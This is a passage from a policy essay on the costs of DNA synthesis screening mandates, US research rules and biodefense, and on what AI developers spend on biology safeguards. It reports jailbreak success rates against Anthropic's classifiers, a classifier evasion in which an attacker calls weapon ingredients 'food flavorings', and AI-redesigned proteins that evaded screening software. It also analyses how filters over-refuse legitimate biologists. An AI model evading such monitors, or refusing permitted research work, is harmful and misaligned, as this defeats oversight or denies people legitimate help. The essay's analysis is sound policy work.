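Suppose, using invented figures, that a DNA order costs $100, screening adds $5 to the cost of filling it, and the elasticities are the two just given. Buyers bear 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5), or 80 percent, of the added cost, which is $4. Suppliers bear the other $1.

The rule follows from asking where the price will settle. Say it rises by *x* dollars. On a $100 order that is also *x* percent, so buyers order 0.5*x* percent less. Suppliers receive *x* dollars more but spend $5 on screening, so they are 5 − *x* dollars worse off on each order and offer 2(5 − *x*) percent less. The price settles where the two reductions are equal:

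0.5*x* = 2(5 − *x*), so *x* = 4

Universities now pay $104, suppliers keep $99 after paying for the screening, and orders fall by 2 percent. If the law had instead required universities to do the screening, at the same $5, the price of DNA would have dropped to $99 and universities would still have paid $104 in total. The side that finds it harder to stop buying or selling bears more of the cost, whichever side the law requires to screen.

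Real buyers of DNA may be even less able to cut their orders when prices rise than the ones in the example. The RAND researchers deliberately make no assumption about who finally bears suppliers' costs, but some of their other numbers allow a rough estimate. They calculate that ordering would cost about 20 percent more if suppliers passed everything on, and they expect EU orders to fall by only 0.6 percent, including orders that buyers take abroad or never place because the rules put them off. That implies a demand elasticity of about 0.03. With the same supply elasticity of 2, the formula leaves buyers with more than 98 percent of the cost. The exact share means little, because the 0.6 percent is an estimate based partly on interviews and hasn't been observed in a real market. The case for a weak response is more solid, because synthetic DNA and RNA usually take up less than 1 percent of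 a research budget, so few projects depend on their price.

Most buyers are drug companies, universities and contract firms that do research or manufacturing for others, according to Hopkins and her co-author, Ishan Mehta. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* notes that in many countries a significant fraction of synthetic DNA goes to government-funded research. For the United States, *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives an estimate that a quarter of research on human pathogens has no federal funding, so three-quarters does. That figure doesn't measure the government's share of DNA purchases, since drug companies also order DNA for work unrelated to pathogens.

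A laboratory that spends 1 percent of a $500,000 grant on synthetic DNA spends $5,000, and a 20 percent price increase would add $1,000. If the funding agency raises the grant to cover the increase, taxpayers pay. Otherwise, the laboratory does slightly less research. A private company would take the money out of its research budget, and its shareholders or customers would bear the cost, depending on how far it could raise its prices. The increase would matter much more to a young company that designs and tests thousands of genes, because DNA is a far larger part of its spending.

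If every DNA supplier has to screen, their customers will probably bear most of the cost, even though critics of the AI companies' proposals usually list suppliers first among those who pay. Taxpayers will contribute much more through research grants than through the small budgets of the agencies that enforce the rules.

### Why suppliers that screen want a mandate

The example assumed that all suppliers had to screen. Under a voluntary system, a supplier that screens competes with others that don't, and its customers can easily go elsewhere. Suppose this makes demand for its DNA much more sensitive to price, with an elasticity of 8 instead of 0.5. By the same formula, its customers would bear 2 ÷ (2 + 8), or 20 percent, of the $5. The supplier could pass on only $1 and would bear the other $4 itself. A mandate would reverse the split, because customers could no longer switch to a cheaper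 supplier that doesn't screen.

Gammack describes the same pressure from inside the industry. He expects that when a supplier must choose between certain revenue and voluntary guidance, "someone will eventually decide that the money matters more". He also wants audits and penalties, because an unenforced mandate would leave careful firms no better off than they are now. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) also complains about competitors that avoid the cost of screening. Hovde, Franz and colleagues cite an expert estimate that a fifth of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

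NTI reported in 2020 that screening was becoming more expensive relative to suppliers' other costs. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* explains that the price of DNA was falling while the wages of the people who review orders were rising. AI-assisted checks may now reverse this trend, but only for suppliers that adopt them.

A supplier also loses very little by skipping screening. IFP points out that the benefits of screening go to the public at large, and that investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA back to the company that made it. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so a supplier can easily dismiss the risk as remote. Economists would call the safety from screening a positive externality, because the supplier isn't paid for providing it.

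Supporters of a mandate seem to claim both that screening is cheap and that it puts careful firms at a serious disadvantage. ChinaTalk's writer argues that large suppliers would avoid screening if it were a real competitive burden, yet firms with about 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity do it voluntarily. The writer also says that smaller rivals can undercut those firms by skipping it. Both claims can be true if profit margins are thin. A 3 percent difference in price hardly matters to a laboratory's budget, but it could be a large part of a supplier's profit on the order. Suppliers also compete on delivery time, and a careful supplier may take longer to ship.

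A mandate would force suppliers that don't screen to start paying for checks or give up American customers. Their views are also the hardest to find in print.

Some foreign suppliers would lose access to the American market, which Franz presents as protection for American suppliers. Scientists told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies send a growing amount of cheap bulk work to China, where only one supplier had declared that it complied with the 2024 federal screening framework. American laboratories that buy from the excluded suppliers would have to pay more for DNA, on top of the cost of screening. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* warns that customers could instead turn to cheaper foreign suppliers that have no duty to screen. The Senate bill would formally prevent this by covering foreign firms that sell to Americans, but American officials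 would find those firms harder to audit than domestic ones.

### Large firms and the rules

A rule that all suppliers must follow can cost some of them much more per order than others. Suppose that staff, audits and secure records cost a supplier $200,000 a year however much it sells (another invented figure). A company that fills 100,000 orders a year pays $2 per order, while one that fills 2,000 pays $100, as much as the whole order cost in the earlier example. The small company can't add $100 to its price if its large competitor adds only $2, so it has to absorb the cost, find a cheaper way to comply, or close.

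Hopkins and Mehta accept that larger suppliers can comply more easily and so stand to gain from regulation, and they worry that rules could entrench those firms. Hovde and colleagues think this unlikely. They say four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk market and would keep competing fiercely with one another. Dozens of smaller firms make long or difficult sequences, where customers pay for technical ability and screening is a small part of the cost. Free software keeps compliance cheap, and regulators could ask less of a start-up that already knows its customers from working closely with them on each order.

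These answers work better for specialist firms than for a newcomer that wants to sell ordinary DNA cheaply. Competition among four large companies doesn't help a new one enter the market. Hovde and colleagues reply that economies of scale in manufacturing already keep newcomers out far more than screening does. They may well be right, but in the same report they expect screening to be more cost-effective in the United States because large companies there can spread fixed costs over more orders, which is the advantage that worries their opponents. Lighter rules would help start-ups, but if those rules allowed weaker checks and not just less paperwork, an attacker would have a reason to order from a start-up.

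Hopkins and Mehta would rely on outside screening companies. A small supplier could buy the service instead of building its own system, and public standards from NIST would specify what it had to buy. Hopkins and Mehta recommend supporting American screening companies with public money, through tax incentives and help with exports. But they warn that requiring outside screening too early could shrink the market.

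Companies that sell screening also have an interest in the rules, since a company gains if the government requires features that only its product has. Free tools limit what these companies can charge, as long as the tools pass the government's tests. Under the November policy, a supplier must use a system that NIST has verified, so whether NIST verifies the free tools matters a lot to small suppliers.

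Suppliers also help decide which sequences count as dangerous. IFP describes the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary body that charitable donors helped to start and that industry members now partly fund through dues. The consortium has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences into categories, and IFP considers the resulting standard ready for regulators to adopt. It did this work because no government had produced a detailed enough list, and it would be odd to write one without the people who handle the orders. But a supplier that helps classify sequences also influences how many orders it will have to review. NIST could guard against this by publishing its reasons for following or departing from the consortium's categories, where it can do so without helping an attacker.

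### Is screening worth its cost?

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, which calculated in December 2025 that every £1 spent on compulsory screening in the United Kingdom would avert £3.50 of losses. Hovde and colleagues say that the study followed the government's usual method for weighing costs and benefits and covered orders longer than 50 base pairs. The benefits come from making pandemics, toxin releases and other biological incidents less likely. IFP puts the net gain at £150 million a year over 20 years. Combined with CLTR's ratio, that implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million.

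The ratio depends heavily on how likely a disaster is without screening. The RAND researchers' adaptation of CLTR's model for the EU shows how the calculation works. They estimate the chance of a harmful event, the chance that it would start in the EU with an order of synthetic DNA, and the chance that screening would prevent it. They multiply these probabilities by each other and by the damage the event would do. They repeat the calculation 1,000 times with different values for more than 200 uncertain inputs and average the results.

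Most of the benefit comes from preventing a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, which the researchers expect would cost the EU between €12 trillion and €28 trillion. They give such an event about a 1 percent chance in 2027, below the 1.5 percent a year that experts gave in a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. They attribute about half of the total risk to accidents and half to attacks. They expect a mandate to stop 35 percent of the attacks, and most of the rest to succeed through foreign suppliers. They assume the mandate would prevent nearly all accidents in laboratories not approved to handle dangerous pathogens, but none in approved ones.

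With these inputs, compulsory screening in the EU averts about €6 of losses for every €1 it costs. The report's summary gives a net benefit of about €4.6 billion a year, which is the figure for 2036. The ten-year average is €3.5 billion. The 90 percent range runs from a net loss of €400 million a year to a gain of €14 billion, and about 7 percent of the simulations end in a loss. Compulsory screening would not be worthwhile if the yearly chance of a large pandemic were below 0.06 percent, or if it drove away or ended more than 11 percent of European research.

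The European result gives the British one less independent support than it seems to, because the two studies use largely the same model. Richard Bruns also co-wrote both RAND's report and the British study's annexes, according to Twist Bioscience's publication list, and Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the IFP guide, commissioned RAND's study. This overlap doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the break-even figures leave a wide margin for error, but the two studies could share mistakes. When a member of the House of Lords asked the British government for its assessment, Lord Vallance replied in February 2026 that officials had seen a presentation of CLTR's analysis and were still monitoring the voluntary guidance of 2024. In his answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), he neither accepted nor disputed the £3.50 figure.

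Even if the ratio is right, a government can't use it to decide whom to charge, because it combines costs and benefits across a whole country, whether or not the same people get both. A laboratory in Leeds might spend an extra £1 and receive a tiny part of the £3.50, while the rest goes to millions of people who will never order DNA. A favorable ratio means the people who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead, but no one is required to compensate them.

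The ratio would also stay much the same if AI developers reimbursed suppliers and laboratories in full, because screening would cost as much and stop the same orders. But AI may have raised the ratio. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave their 1.5 percent estimate for a world with current AI capabilities, and if AI has made a pandemic more likely, it has also made screening more valuable.

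## What do laboratory rules and biodefense cost biologists and taxpayers?

Under NSTM-6, biologists who work on federal grants can lose their funding if they buy DNA from an uncertified supplier. A separate federal policy, released in July 2026, bars federal money for some experiments and adds paperwork for many others. Much of the burden from these rules and from the national budget for fighting epidemics has little to do with what the AI companies asked for, though a critic could blame the companies for all of it.

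### Penalties and paperwork under NSTM-6

Most laboratories should find the purchasing rule easy to follow. If their usual supplier gets certified, they can keep buying from it, perhaps at a slightly higher price. The penalties are more likely to change how laboratories behave.

NTI explains that NSTM-6 ties compliance to federal payment decisions under the False Claims Act. Under that act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" covers reckless disregard for the truth but not an honest mistake. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what they recover, so a university also has to consider what its own employees might report.

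Besides the immediate loss of funding, a violation can bar a researcher from further funding for up to five years, and it can count against the whole institution.

The laboratory in the earlier example spent $5,000 of a $500,000 grant on synthetic DNA. Under these terms, one careless order puts the whole grant at risk, and possibly other people's grants. A university's lawyers are unlikely to let a graduate student place orders alone. They will probably send orders through a central office and reject any supplier whose status is in doubt. These precautions take staff time even if nobody breaks the rule. RAND's figure of €69 million a year for paperwork and purchasing in the EU is a rough guide to the routine cost. American universities may well spend proportionately more because they have so much at stake.

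Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to create a huge amount of extra work for biosafety officers, the staff who oversee hazardous research at each institution. His remark appeared in Phie Jacobs's article for *Science*, which 王 summarized in Chinese. Esvelt signed the June letter and welcomes the policy, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. But the summary includes no estimate of the hours or money involved.

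The policy covers only newly made benchtop synthesizers, as Gigi Gronvall pointed out in the same article, so laboratories don't have to pay to replace machines they already own. But those older machines remain open to misuse. The government encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy them back, but does not require it.

Supporters of screening also want to keep the burden on biologists small. Monrad and colleagues at Sentinel Bio list four conditions for calling DNA security a success by 2030. One is that legitimate customers can still get genetic material cheaply and with little trouble. Another is enough uncertainty that an attacker can't easily tell which supplier might let an order through. These two conditions partly conflict, because grantees have to know exactly which suppliers are certified, and the same information would show an attacker which firms to avoid.

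President Trump's Executive Order 14292, signed in May 2025, told agencies to write these penalties into life sciences grants thirteen months before the AI executives' letter to Congress, so the executives did not originate them. In July 2025, *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from ARI, which is not an AI company, advised the White House science office to apply the purchasing requirement to whole institutions and to all federal research funding related to DNA synthesis. ARI expected this to speed up the adoption of screening. A university that must comply for some of its researchers will probably find it simplest to use certified suppliers for all of them.

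Biologists with federal grants would therefore face NSTM-6 even if no AI executive had signed anything. The executives and their co-signatories instead asked Congress to impose a duty on suppliers across the whole market. If Congress agreed, the newly affected biologists would be those with private funding. They would have no federal grant to lose, but they would have fewer suppliers to choose from and more questions to answer about their orders.

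### The research policy of July 2026

The White House science office approved its policy on high-risk research on July 20, 2026, and released it on July 28. It replaces a 2024 policy on research that could help both medicine and weapons-making, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. The new rules can apply to any biological agent or toxin, depending on what could happen if the work went wrong, rather than only to a limited list of pathogens as before.

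The policy restricts two categories of research, which Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes in detail. The first is "dangerous gain-of-function" research. To fall into it, a project must work with an agent or toxin that could cause significant harm to society, and must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent or toxin more harmful
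- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist drugs or escape detection
- making it more stable, or easier to transmit or disperse
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a human population more susceptible to it
- recreating an agent that no longer exists in nature

Federal agencies may not pay for such work in the United States or through a foreign partner. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, a favorable account written for the campaign group Biosafety Now, Wain-Hobson (2026) writes that the ban would cover attempts to bring back the 1918 influenza virus and experiments like those in which Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka adapted bird flu into a new human pathogen.

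The second category is research with foreign partners. Federally funded scientists may not collaborate on covered research with "entities of concern", and they face limits on working in countries whose safety oversight falls below American standards.

Much of the new work falls on the principal investigator, the scientist in charge of a grant. Investigators and their institutions must first identify any project that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. For each such project, the investigator and a review body that the institution must set up have to weigh the risks against the benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The project can then go on to further review. A new independent board will serve all the federal agencies. Institutions must also appoint a contact for these matters.

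Investigators and institutions also have to attest that their proposed research is not dangerous gain-of-function work, and this requirement applies well beyond virology. The University of Notre Dame's compliance page *Life Sciences Research* reproduces the policy's definition of life sciences research, which covers every discipline and application of biology, including bioinformatics and pharmaceutical research. A scientist who studies drought in wheat would presumably have to make the same declaration as one who studies influenza.

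Each declaration may take little time. Suppose a university proposes 1,000 life sciences projects a year and spends two hours on each declaration. These figures are invented, but they would add up to 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one full-time employee. A small college would sign fewer declarations but would still need a review body, perhaps for only a handful of projects. The few laboratories that work on dangerous pathogens face a much larger burden, because they could lose a whole line of research. Cobb reports that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) suspended some projects in June 2025 and that they will stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance and set up the reviews.

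Scientific societies objected mainly to the breadth of the categories. ASM (2026), the microbiologists' professional society, said it supported strong oversight but warned that shutting down some of this research would make it harder to respond to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and better training instead of risking a ban on work that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Infection Control Today (2026) reported that scientists also worried that vague wording would discourage work the government did not mean to stop. Many of these concerns were already circulating in July 2025, when ASM and many other societies wrote to the government about how it would carry out the executive order.

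Microbiologists may be right about the policy's breadth even though they have an interest in continued funding for microbiology. A principal investigator who is unsure whether an experiment "could potentially" make a virus more transmissible can propose a different one. Nobody would record that decision as a refusal, so its effect on research would be hard to measure. Officials reply that the policy isn't meant to impede basic research or its publication, and doesn't prohibit developing medical countermeasures against bioterrorism.

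The policy's cost will depend on guidance that agencies had 120 days to write. In September 2026, Pandora Report (2026) carried a request for comments on a preliminary white paper by David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz about what the guidance should contain. The burden could also spread to similar, privately funded research. According to CIDRAP, a government working group will explore ways to manage the risks of that research.

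### Did AI companies ask for the research policy?

The AI executives' June letter to Congress does not ask for limits on research, and the dates make it an unlikely cause of the July policy. NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the policy carries out Section 4 of Executive Order 14292. NIH had issued instructions for suspending or ending dangerous gain-of-function projects by June 2025, a year before the letter. The political argument behind the policy is even older. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* places the policy amid the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and mentions the letter only as a separate development.

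A company that lobbied for the policy would be partly responsible for the burden on biologists. A critic could show such lobbying by producing a filing, a meeting record or a public statement in which the company asked for limits on research. The June letter isn't evidence of such lobbying, and neither is the fact that AI companies and the White House both worry about biological weapons.

The policy restricts AI less than laboratory work. Scientists can use federal money for purely computational research, including software that designs new biological agents, unless the research involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to use such a design to make or modify a dangerous agent. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments in AI.

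This mostly benefits computational biologists, because they are the ones who apply for these grants, though it looks like a favor to AI developers. A condition on research grants would have little effect on a company that trains its models with investors' money. The government would need a different kind of rule to control what such a company releases.

### Model safeguards also burden biologists

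Stricter safeguards on AI models, which some critics would prefer, would also hinder biologists, because a model cannot easily distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one. Both might ask how a virus enters a human cell or why a culture keeps dying. A developer that tries to block the impostor will sometimes refuse the researcher's question too, or send it to a weaker model.

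The ChinaTalk writer's complaint about Anthropic's safeguards is weak evidence of how often this happens. The uplift studies are also weak evidence, because Zhang and colleagues gave AI to novices rather than working biologists, and Hong and colleagues used models without the safety classifiers.

A developer's overall refusal rate can also hide the burden on biologists. Suppose, with invented figures, that one question in 1,000 is about dangerous pathogens, and that a filter blocks a tenth of those and nothing else. The developer could truthfully report that it refuses only 0.01 percent of all questions, yet a virologist who asks 20 questions a day about dangerous pathogens would be refused twice a day on average. To measure the burden, researchers would need the refusal rate for questions that working biologists ask, broken down by field. They would also need to count questions sent to a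 weaker model, which a refusal rate misses because the user still gets an answer, though a worse one.

The same filter would stop far more harmless people than attackers. Suppose one in 100,000 people who ask about pathogens means harm, and the filter catches 90 percent of attackers and wrongly stops 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 people, it would probably stop the one attacker and about 1,000 others. A developer might accept that many mistakes if the attacker could start an epidemic, but the 1,000 would have good reason to complain.

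DNA suppliers also get false alarms, but when their software flags an order, a reviewer can ask the customer for an explanation. An automatic refusal by a chatbot costs the developer much less than such a review, partly because nobody has to read the biologist's explanation. Instead, the biologist spends time rewording the question or looking elsewhere.

Developers could reduce this by checking who their biology users are and lifting some filters for those who qualify. Biologists would then have to prove their affiliation and a legitimate purpose, as they already do when they order DNA. The shared credential that IFP proposes for DNA customers could, in principle, be used for both. This would help established scientists more than students, doctors and science writers, who may have no institution to vouch for them and never order DNA.

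Biologists would therefore still face a burden if the duty moved from suppliers to AI developers, since they would have fewer problems placing orders but more using AI models. The move would matter more for suppliers, who would spend less on compliance, and for taxpayers, who would pay for fewer inspections.

### What taxpayers pay to run screening

When screening raises the price of DNA, taxpayers already pay part of the increase through research grants. 王 reports that NSTM-6 also adds work for the government itself, and that the White House gave much of this work to NIST without enough money to do it.

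RAND's estimates for enforcement and administration in Europe total €18.5 million a year, which suggests that this work need not cost much. American costs could differ considerably, because NIST's duties include continual testing and NSTM-6 covers only buyers with federal money, but they are still likely to be small compared with what suppliers and laboratories spend.

However, a shortage of even a few million dollars could cause NIST to fall behind in verifying screening systems. Few suppliers could then earn certification, and biologists with federal grants would have few places to buy DNA. Small suppliers might wait longest because they depend on outside software. The delays would cost laboratories more than Congress had saved at NIST.

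NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test and verify screening systems, including against AI-designed sequences. Authorization would give the work a firmer legal basis, but Congress would normally have to fund it in a separate appropriations law.

The tests will also have to continue, because a system that passes this year may fail next year. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in which AI-redesigned protein sequences got past screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the study appeared. But someone has to pay for regular updates and make sure suppliers install them.

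This is one of the few public expenses that AI has plainly created. Charging it to the companies behind the June letter would be hard, because other organizations also make biological design tools. The *Hindustan Times* article also describes how Stanford and the Arc Institute, a non-profit, used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. If whoever made the updates to screening software necessary should pay for them, universities and non-profit institutes would owe some of the cost, and taxpayers fund much of their research.

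### Biodefense and the part that AI adds

General biodefense costs far more than running a screening system. For fiscal year 2024, Congress appropriated about $1 billion for BARDA, the agency that supports the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It appropriated another $825 million for Project BioShield, which buys medical defenses against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and $980 million for the Strategic National Stockpile. The total, about $2.8 billion, is only part of what the federal government spends on outbreaks.

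The government pays for much of biodefense because markets provide too little of it. If a city tests its sewage and finds a new virus early, everyone nearby is safer. One person's safety doesn't reduce another's, and the city can't withhold the benefit from people who don't pay. Economists call something with these two properties a public good. A dose of vaccine is different because a clinic can sell it to one person and not another, but the person who takes it may also protect others by not infecting them.

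Most of these programs also have uses unrelated to AI. A hospital needs the same beds and protective equipment whether a pandemic is natural or man-made. Deliberate attacks were also a public expense long before chatbots existed. According to the *Hindustan Times* article, anthrax mailed to American offices in 2001 made 22 people ill and killed five of them, about 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost more than $200 million.

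Only the extra biodefense spending that AI makes necessary could therefore count as a subsidy to AI developers. Comparing what a sensible government would spend in a world with AI and in one without it would give a better estimate of that extra than the increase in the budget since ChatGPT came out, because COVID-19 gave governments another good reason to spend more and politics can move a budget in either direction.

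For a simple version, suppose that a certain amount of spending, *H*, halves the damage the country can expect from outbreaks each year, and that the same amount again halves what remains. The government should keep spending until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of damage. With these assumptions, it always stops at the same level of remaining damage, however large the danger was at the start. If AI multiplies the danger by *m*, the government has to spend enough to bring the damage back down to that level:

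extra spending = *H* × log₂(*m*)

The logarithm counts how many halvings the government needs. If AI doubled the danger, one more halving would cancel the increase and cost *H*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government already spends $4 billion a year, *H* is $1 billion, and deliberate attacks account for a tenth of the expected damage from all outbreaks. If AI increases the damage expected from attacks by half, the total rises by 5 percent and *m* is 1.05. The extra spending, which is the most that anyone could call a subsidy, would be about $70 million a year.

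The simpler method of dividing the whole budget by share of the danger would charge AI developers almost three times too much, because most of the budget would be worth spending even without AI. AI accounts for nearly 5 percent of the danger in this example, so developers would be charged nearly 5 percent of the budget, or about $190 million.

The government might also leave its biodefense budget unchanged. Taxpayers would then pay nothing extra, but expected damage would rise by about $70 million a year. The public would bear roughly the same cost through a greater risk of illness and death instead of through taxes. A flat budget therefore doesn't prove that AI developers have imposed no cost on anyone.

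The multiplier for attacks matters a great deal, and the evidence on it varies widely. The example's 1.5 is close to the very uncertain 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks, though completing a task in a supervised laboratory falls far short of carrying out a successful attack. Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected a much larger effect. Their median estimate for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match leading virologists at solving laboratory problems.

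In the example, a fivefold increase in the danger from attacks would raise *m* to 1.4 and the extra spending to about $485 million a year, seven times the first estimate. The survey's figures are judgments about a rare event, and they cover accidents as well as attacks. They estimate only risk, so calculating what developers might owe would also require estimates of how much harm attacks add to that from natural disease and how much protection each additional dollar buys.

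## What do AI developers pay to prevent biological misuse?

AI developers do not appear to publish their total spending on keeping their models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic comes closest, having published how much computing power its filters use and how often they block harmless questions. These figures are self-reported, as are nearly all others on model safeguards.

The fairness objection would fail if developers already spent about as much on prevention as they want DNA suppliers to spend. Filters add little to developers' spending because they have become very cheap to run. Developers may lose more by keeping biologists away from their best models, but they have not put a figure on the lost sales.

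### Filters

Anthropic's filters, which it calls classifiers, are themselves AI systems. To build them, the company first writes rules about what it allows. For instance, a student can get help with chemistry homework, but not with making a chemical on the strictest weapons-control list. The company then generates practice conversations from the rules and trains the classifiers on them.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of Anthropic's filters increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the second version increases the computing needed by about 1 percent and refuses 0.05 percent of harmless questions.

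Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. First, a simple program checks the internal numbers a model computes as it writes an answer, which adds almost nothing to the cost. The program passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. A filter that checked only the answer could miss dangerous ingredients if an attacker had told the model to call them "food flavorings". Reading both together had raised computing costs by 50 percent before Anthropic added the first stage.

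Suppose, for illustration, that a developer spends $1 billion a year on the computing it needs to answer users. The first version would cost it $237 million a year and the second $10 million. Applying RAND's European estimate to the American market put the private costs of DNA screening at roughly $320 million a year. To spend that much, a developer would need a yearly computing bill of $1.35 billion with the first version or $32 billion with the second. Several developers run filters, so their combined spending is higher than any one company's.

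Inexpensive protection can still be effective. Anthropic reports that the first version of its filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Testers then spent over 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat the second version and found one serious weakness. Even at an assumed $200 an hour, their time would have cost only about $340,000. The salaries of the researchers who designed the filters probably came to much more.

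Developers may also pass some of the cost on to their customers. Anthropic acknowledges that its first filters made the models more expensive to use, so its customers probably paid part of the cost, as laboratories do for DNA screening.

### Tests

Developers also test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. They usually publish the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes trials of whether the model helped people plan to acquire a weapon, difficult virology tasks, and sessions in which experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Another test measured whether the model could help someone get past DNA suppliers' screening. If the developer shared those results, suppliers could use them to find gaps in their screening.

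Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the White House that such tests are costly, perhaps too costly for start-ups and universities, but they gave no price (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025), in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*). The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allows a rough cost estimate for the most demanding kind. If all 153 participants had attended all 39 four-hour sessions, they would have spent nearly 24,000 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $50 an hour for their time and supervision, that comes to about $1.2 million, before materials and rent.

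A university department would struggle to pay that for each model it released. For a company with $500 million a year in AI revenue, it would be about a quarter of 1 percent of that revenue. The $500 million figure is one of the size thresholds in the *Advanced AI Framework*, where Anthropic (2026) proposes new legal duties for large developers.

Automated tests are much cheaper because a computer can run and score them. Anthropic (2026) says in its Transparency Hub that it used only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, because it was less capable than the company's leading models. Anthropic still uses human experts to judge its strongest models. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, highlighted how much Anthropic's verdict depended on this human work. Testing will therefore probably remain a real expense for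 each new leading model, even as filters get cheaper.

### Restricted access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 with filters that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, and in August it narrowed the filters. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's own testing. But requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

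Drug companies and research institutes have money to spend on AI, so this restriction could be expensive for Anthropic. But blocked biologists may still pay for the weaker model, so the revenue Anthropic loses depends on how many switch to a competitor.

The broad block on biology also let Anthropic start selling Fable 5 sooner to programmers, lawyers and other customers. Anthropic says the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months until the safeguards had improved. The block cost the company money compared with selling the model without restrictions, but probably less than waiting would have.

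Anthropic has since created a program that gives verified life scientists access to several models with looser biology filters. It also offers Mythos 5.1, a version of its Fable 5.1 model, only to vetted users. Somebody has to check these applicants, but Anthropic doesn't say how many staff this takes or what it costs.

Other developers have published less about costs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind are also expanding their biological testing and access controls, according to OODA Loop's *‘All it will take is one screw-up’*, a summary of a press report. It quotes Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind reviews and investigates suspicious activity on the company's models. Such a team is a continuing expense, but the summary doesn't give a figure.

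Figures are even harder to find for security and for the removal of dangerous training data. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, lists protection against the theft of model weights among the company's biological safeguards, since a thief who had these trained parameters could run the model without any filters. But a developer would guard its weights even if there were no biological risk, because they are its most valuable trade secret. Only security beyond what it would buy for commercial reasons should count as spending on biosecurity. Anthropic's model summaries mention only general "cleaning and filtering methods" for training data, without giving a cost or describing any removal of biological material.

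### What triggers the safeguards

Anthropic decides how strictly to guard a model partly by checking it against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but concluded that it had not reached CB-2. Expert testers found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made mistakes that a non-expert would miss. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model from replacing a scarce human expert.

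The company gave five of its recent models the same verdict on both thresholds, yet it guards them in three different ways:

| Claude model | Who can use it | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | General public | Filters against help with known weapons |
| Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 | General public | Broader filters that also limit research questions with both good and harmful uses |
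| Mythos 5.1 | Vetted users | Safeguards designed to allow work in the life sciences and cybersecurity |

The thresholds don't fully determine what Anthropic spends or which customers it turns away. Opus 5.5 has stricter filters than its CB-1 status requires. In a report that WDBO quoted in September 2026, Anthropic explained that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

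Anthropic has also changed the CB-2 threshold from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make new weapons to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 would therefore seem to have crossed the threshold as it was originally worded.

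The change has not obviously weakened protection, since Anthropic still applied its broader biology filters. But it shows how freely a developer can change a standard it sets itself. A DNA supplier seeking NSTM-6 certification can't redefine which orders are dangerous, because NIST maintains the list and tests the supplier's system against it.

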